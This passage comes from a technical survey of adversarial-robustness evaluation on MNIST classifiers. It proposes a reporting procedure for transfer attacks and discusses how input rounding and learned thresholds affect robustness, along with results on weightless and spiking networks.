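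### A reporting procedure

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems on MNIST with little compute, because the networks are small enough to train dozens of them. The procedure below combines published recommendations with lessons from the MNIST experiments. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, not an established standard.

1. State what the attacker has, including training digits, architecture, knowledge of the defence and any answers from the target. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming an attacker who is unaware of the defence.
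2. Train at least three targets from different seeds, so that the results describe the defence and not one lucky training run.
3. Train four kinds of surrogate: the target's architecture with and without its defence, and a different architecture with and without it. Five seeds of each kind give 20 surrogates. This meets the minimum of five that Cox and Bunzel prefer and also shows how much the seed matters. Don't select surrogates by their own robustness scores, since Fenaux and colleagues found no clear link between those scores and transfer.
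4. Attack each surrogate with FGSM, PGD using cross-entropy, PGD using the margin loss with κ = 50, and a momentum method. Then attack the five surrogates of each kind together. Adding I-FGSM would help little, because Carlini and colleagues consider it nearly identical to PGD.
5. Choose the step size and number of steps on a stand-in target, trained in the same way as the real ones, using digits outside the test set. Fix these settings before attacking the real targets.
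6. Save the attacked digits as PNG files, reload them and check that no pixel has changed by more than 76 steps of brightness.
7. Run every saved digit through every target and publish whether each answer was right, along with the code and the trained networks.

Mamede and colleagues' results support using several attacks on each surrogate, because the best surrogate can depend on the attack. With AutoAttack, sharing the target's architecture raised success by 22.3 points and sharing its pretraining raised it by 9.4. With CW-EOT, the gains were 13.5 and 21.3 points, respectively.

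For each target, the report should give clean accuracy, the average score for each kind of surrogate with its spread across seeds, the lowest single score, and the per-image worst case. It should also state how many attacked versions of each digit went into the worst case, and give the error rate on all digits and on those the target classified correctly before the attack. Testing the target on an equal number of random-noise versions of each digit would show how much of the worst case comes from repeated attempts alone.

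The same statistics at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 show whether the attacks are working. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could replace every digit with the same gray square, which the target would classify correctly only about a tenth of the time. If the target's accuracy is still 60% under a transfer attack at ε = 0.5, the attack is missing most of the errors it could cause.

The white-box check should include AutoAttack and PGD with both losses and many restarts. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to confirm that the extra steps don't cause more errors, and running the attack on a similar undefended network, where it should succeed easily. If a transferred image fools the model on any digit where the white-box attack fails, that is a reason to look for gradient masking.

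Two kinds of query attack test the target without using its gradients. SPSA estimates a gradient from changes in the target's scores, and the Boundary Attack needs only its predicted labels. Both should do worse than the white-box attack, with few exceptions on individual digits. The report should list the number of queries and keep these results separate from the transfer scores, since a query attacker has more access to the target than a transfer attacker.

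If we count a digit as lost when any of these attacks fools the target, the attacks together give one upper bound on robust accuracy. If 1,180 of 10,000 test digits are lost, and a certified method proves that no permitted change can fool the target on 6,000 others, then robust accuracy on this test set is between 60.0% and 88.2%.

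## What is peculiar to MNIST

An attacker who can change every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 is weaker than they may seem, because a classifier can remove most of the changes by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Tramèr and colleagues report that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. They know of no equally simple trick for ImageNet photographs, so a defence that does well on MNIST may do much worse on harder datasets.

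### Rounding the input

Suppose a network rounds every pixel before classifying the digit, to 0 if it is below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and darken a white one only to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. The attacker can change the rounded value only if the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8. On average, about 47 of an image's 784 pixels are in that range.

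The linear target from the earlier worked example shows how much this helps. White-box FGSM lowered its lead of 2 by 11.76, or by 5.88 if clipping canceled half of the moves. With rounding, each of the 47 exposed pixels can flip by a full 1 instead of moving by 0.3. Each weight is still +0.05 or −0.05, so the largest possible reduction is

47 × 0.05 × 1 = 2.35.

The attacker achieves that large a reduction only if every flip hurts the correct class. If half do, the reduction is about 1.2 and the target still classifies the digit correctly.

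Tramèr and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary convolutional network, without adversarial training. White-box I-FGSM at ε = 0.3 caused errors on at most 11.4% of digits, about the same as the 10.7% error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network under the strongest PGD attack.

The 11.4% may be too low, because rounding masks gradients by making them zero almost everywhere. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked a rounding network in several ways that avoid this problem, including computing the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged and estimating it from small changes in the network's output. Counting a digit as lost if any attack succeeded, they measured 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3, against 0% for an ordinary convolutional network and 88% for the PGD-trained one.

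PGD training's 24-point lead over rounding is substantial, although Schott and colleagues conclude that PGD training does not do much better. Rounding, which takes almost no computation, seems to provide a large part of the robustness that PGD training achieves on MNIST.

### The thresholds that PGD training finds

PGD training arrives at something similar without any instruction to do so. As mentioned earlier, the three working first-layer filters in the contest's PGD-trained networks act as brightness thresholds. Mądry and colleagues write each one as

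ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the brightness of one pixel, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. With α = 1, the output is 0 for any pixel darker than β, so changing a pixel that starts below β − ε has no effect.

The table compares this filter with rounding for a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.3. The last two columns give every output the attacker can produce.

| Original pixel | Range the attacker can reach | After rounding | After ReLU(x − 0.5) |
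|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Both methods protect the black background completely, but only rounding also protects the white strokes. The ReLU filter passes on changes in a white pixel's brightness, so the attacker can cut the filter's output for that pixel from 0.5 to 0.2.

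Mądry and colleagues tried to build a robust network without adversarial training by manually adding the features they had found in PGD-trained networks, but a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test digit. The later layers of the PGD-trained networks had evidently learned something too, which may be one reason why copying the filters didn't work. The second-layer weights were sparse, and the class biases were far from uniform. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack, and that the networks became less likely to predict them.

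### Attacks outside the pixel budget

A threshold protects a pixel only if the attacker can't push the pixel's value across it. Several groups have tested PGD-trained networks from Madry's group with changes outside the usual perturbation budget.

| Change to the digit | Network's accuracy | Within 0.3 of the original at every pixel? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 20°, then I-FGSM at ε = 0.3 | 65% | No, only the I-FGSM step is |
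| Rotation by 20° and five random pixel flips, then I-FGSM at ε = 0.3 | Under 50% | No, only the I-FGSM step is |
| Any change to at most 12 pixels | 0% | No |
| Any change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.5 | 35% | Not required |
| Elastic-net examples from three undefended surrogates | 5.5% | No, the largest change averages 0.97 |
| Structure-preserving transformation | 9.80% | No, it has no limit |

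In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rotation alone caused errors on less than 5% of digits, so most of the damage came from combining it with I-FGSM. Their rounding network also fell to 65%. Rotating an image usually blends neighboring pixels, which would create more of the mid-gray values that thresholds don't protect. The training digits were also upright, which may have contributed to the drop.

Schott and colleagues ran the tests with a 12-pixel limit and with an ℓ2 limit. When the attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount, the PGD-trained network did worse than an undefended network, which kept 19% accuracy. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the PGD-trained network on half of the digits, compared with nine for the undefended network. This fits the threshold explanation, because an attacker who can turn a black pixel white can cross any threshold.

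The ℓ2 test also shows how misleading transferred examples can be. At a perturbation length of 1.5, transferred examples left the PGD-trained network with 94% accuracy, and an ℓ2 version of I-FGSM that used the network's own gradients left it with 88%. The Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 37%, and all the attacks together reduced it to 35%. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, but they had measured it with PGD.

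A slightly larger pixel budget changes the ranking of defences. Schott and colleagues propose a classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the class whose model best explains the image. A version that also rounds its input, Binary ABS, had 77% accuracy at ε = 0.3, 11 points below the PGD-trained network. At 0.35 it would have been well ahead, because the median change needed to fool it was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the PGD-trained network.

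Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to raise the limit by training the same network with PGD at larger budgets. At ε = 0.3, it reached 91.14% accuracy under attack. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, the score a network would get by labelling every test digit a 1. They consider this understandable because such large changes are plainly visible. But the Binary ABS result suggests that a classifier can resist many changes of this size, so the drop may be a failure of the training method.

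Sharma and Chen's main experiment is a transfer attack without the pixel limit. The elastic-net attack (EAD) looks for an image x′ that minimizes

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The first term falls as the surrogate becomes more confident in a wrong answer, until that answer leads by κ. The second term sums the absolute pixel changes, which favors changing a few pixels by a lot and leaving most alone. The weight β applies to this second term and is unrelated to the filters' thresholds.

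The surrogates were undefended networks with the target's architecture. At κ = 30, examples made on one surrogate fooled the PGD-trained target on 44.9% of 1,000 test digits, and examples made on three surrogates together fooled it on 94.5%. The successful examples from three surrogates changed pixels by 4% on average, though the most altered pixel moved almost all the way from black to white or the reverse. PGD from the same three surrogates succeeded 99.9% of the time, but it needed ε = 0.8, more than enough to turn any digit gray, and changed pixels by about 35% on average.

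Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, dropped the limit altogether. Their attack replaces each gray level with another, using the same rule for the whole image:

g(x) = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ x^γᵢ).

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The exponents γᵢ are fixed, and the attacker trains the 11 weights wᵢ to raise a classifier's loss. Pixels that start with the same brightness end with the same brightness, so people can usually still read the digit. As written, the formula turns every black pixel into a gray of 0.5, whatever the weights, so the whole background exceeds the 0.3 limit.

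The black-box network from the MNIST contest scored 9.80% on these images, compared with 92.76% for the best entry within the rules. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a bit unfair. Transfer may also explain little of the result, because exactly 980 of the 10,000 test digits are 0s, so a network that labeled every image 0 would score 9.80%. Peng and colleagues noticed that images with the same new gray levels often received the same label, and suggest that networks classify unfamiliar images mainly by brightness. Testing the target on digits with an arbitrary gray background, chosen without a surrogate, would show how much the attack's training adds.

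### Surrogates without thresholds

Thresholds may also explain part of the resistance to transfer attacks, though this is only a hypothesis. An ordinary surrogate can have useful gradients across the black background. Adversarial examples made on it may therefore contain hundreds of gray background pixels that fool the surrogate but have no effect on a target with thresholds.

These changes don't reduce how much the attacker can alter other pixels, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. They could still weaken the attack. After its first few steps, PGD computes gradients on an image with a gray background, while the target still receives a black one. The gradients at the few pixels that matter may then be wrong for the target.

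Rounding also leaves the attacker less room for error. In the linear example without rounding, the surrogate needed the right sign on about 58.5% of the pixels. With rounding, each flip changes the lead by 0.05, so overcoming a lead of 2 takes 40 helpful flips. Even if flipping any of the 47 exposed pixels could hurt the correct class, the surrogate would need to be right on about 85% of them.

If the hypothesis is correct, a surrogate with thresholds like the target's should produce better attacks than one without them. The evidence from PGD-trained surrogates is mixed. Wang and Yu's PGD-trained surrogate produced better attacks on MNIST than their undefended one, but in the public contest the undefended surrogate did better.

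Schott and colleagues list transfer attacks separately, so their results allow another check. They made each perturbation on a substitute network, then searched for the smallest multiple of it that fooled the target. This search uses the target's outputs, so the attacker has more information than in a pure transfer attack. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3.

| Target | Transfer attacks only | All ℓ∞ attacks |
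|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network with rounding | 85% | 64% |
| PGD-trained network | 92% | 88% |
| Binary ABS | 88% | 77% |
| Nearest neighbor | 78% | 22% |
| ABS | 73% | 8% |

Transferred examples found every error on the ordinary network but fewer than half of the errors on the one with rounding, as the hypothesis predicts. But they missed far more on ABS and the nearest-neighbor classifier, neither of which rounds its input, so a surrogate can evidently be a poor match for a target for reasons unrelated to thresholds. The transfer scores ranked the six targets correctly, but they showed ABS as only 19 points less robust than the PGD-trained network, while the combined attacks showed a gap of at least 80 points.

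### Transfer tests of new kinds of network

Researchers still use MNIST transfer attacks to test unfamiliar models, especially ones without ordinary gradients. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that store binary patterns in lookup tables instead of learning weights. The classifier first compares each pixel with b evenly spaced thresholds. A single threshold rounds each pixel at 0.5, and adding more makes the code finer without changing the rest of the design.

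The surrogate was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and no thresholds. Coutinho and colleagues trained it to reproduce the target's output scores, then attacked it at ε = 0.15. Among examples that fooled the surrogate on digits the target had classified correctly, the transfer columns below give the share that also fooled the target. The last column gives the success rate of a query attack on the correctly classified digits in a sample of 200 test images.

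| Thresholds per pixel | Pixels whose code can change | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PGD | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.87% | 8.69% | 7.43% | 4.18% | 60.2% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 7.09% | 13.57% | 15.00% | 8.22% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 21.15% | 30.99% | 25.45% | 17.12% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 100% | 23.61% | 35.66% | 39.68% | 30.80% | 94.8% |

Finer codes made attacks transfer four to seven times as often, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%. In every row, the attack fooled the surrogate on 89% to 95% of digits, so a weaker attack on the surrogate can't explain the low transfer rates at the top of the table.

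The number of exposed pixels explains only part of the pattern. With six thresholds, the lowest is 1/7, or about 0.143, which is low enough for black pixels to cross. The share of exposed pixels rises almost tenfold from the row above, but FGSM's transfer rate rises by only 2.5 points. I-FGSM also beat FGSM in every row, which counts against the idea that iterative attacks suffer most when the surrogate lacks the target's thresholds.

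The query attack fooled the single-threshold target on 60.2% of digits, so the low transfer rates don't show that coarse codes make these classifiers robust. The query attack had a different limit, an ℓ2 length of 3, which is enough to move 36 black pixels to the threshold at 0.5. At ε = 0.15, an attacker can't move even one black pixel that far. The gap between the two attacks could therefore come from the different limits as well as from the surrogate. Running the query attack at ε = 0.15 and adding a surrogate with the target's thresholds would separate the two causes.

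The position of the thresholds matters as much as their number. Coutinho and colleagues also tested BTHOWeN, a related classifier that sets each pixel's thresholds from the mean and spread of its training values, so the thresholds cluster around common values. Random noise of ±0.1 reduced its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and an otherwise unchanged design, accuracy was 94.16% on clean digits and 94.33% with the same noise. Near-binary pixels are an advantage only if the thresholds are well away from the most common pixel values.

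Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, compared ordinary and spiking targets with the same convolutional layers on MNIST and two other datasets. They trained surrogates on the labels each target returned, using up to 102,400 queries, and used I-FGSM on the surrogates to make adversarial examples at ε = 64/255, or about 0.25. On average, examples aimed at a particular wrong class transferred 54% less often to the spiking targets than to the ordinary ones.

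The comparison favored the spiking network, because every surrogate was an ordinary network with the same architecture as the ordinary target. The spiking target's answers were also partly random. At each of ten time steps, a pixel produces a pulse with a probability equal to its brightness. Clean MNIST digits consist mostly of pure black pixels, which never pulse, and pure white pixels, which always do, so the target gave its most common answer 99.7% of the time. On images of random noise, that figure fell to 63.6%. The gray pixels in an attacker's queries add the same kind of randomness, which puts wrong labels into the surrogate's training set.

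Moshruba and Parsa tested this by sending each MNIST query five times and keeping the most common label. With the total number of queries unchanged, targeted transfer rose to the level seen on the ordinary target. Most of the apparent resistance to these attacks on MNIST therefore came from noisy labels, and architecture seems to have mattered little. They used one trained target of each kind per dataset and varied the seed only for the surrogates and the pulses, so the results can't show how much either target's vulnerability would change if it were retrained.
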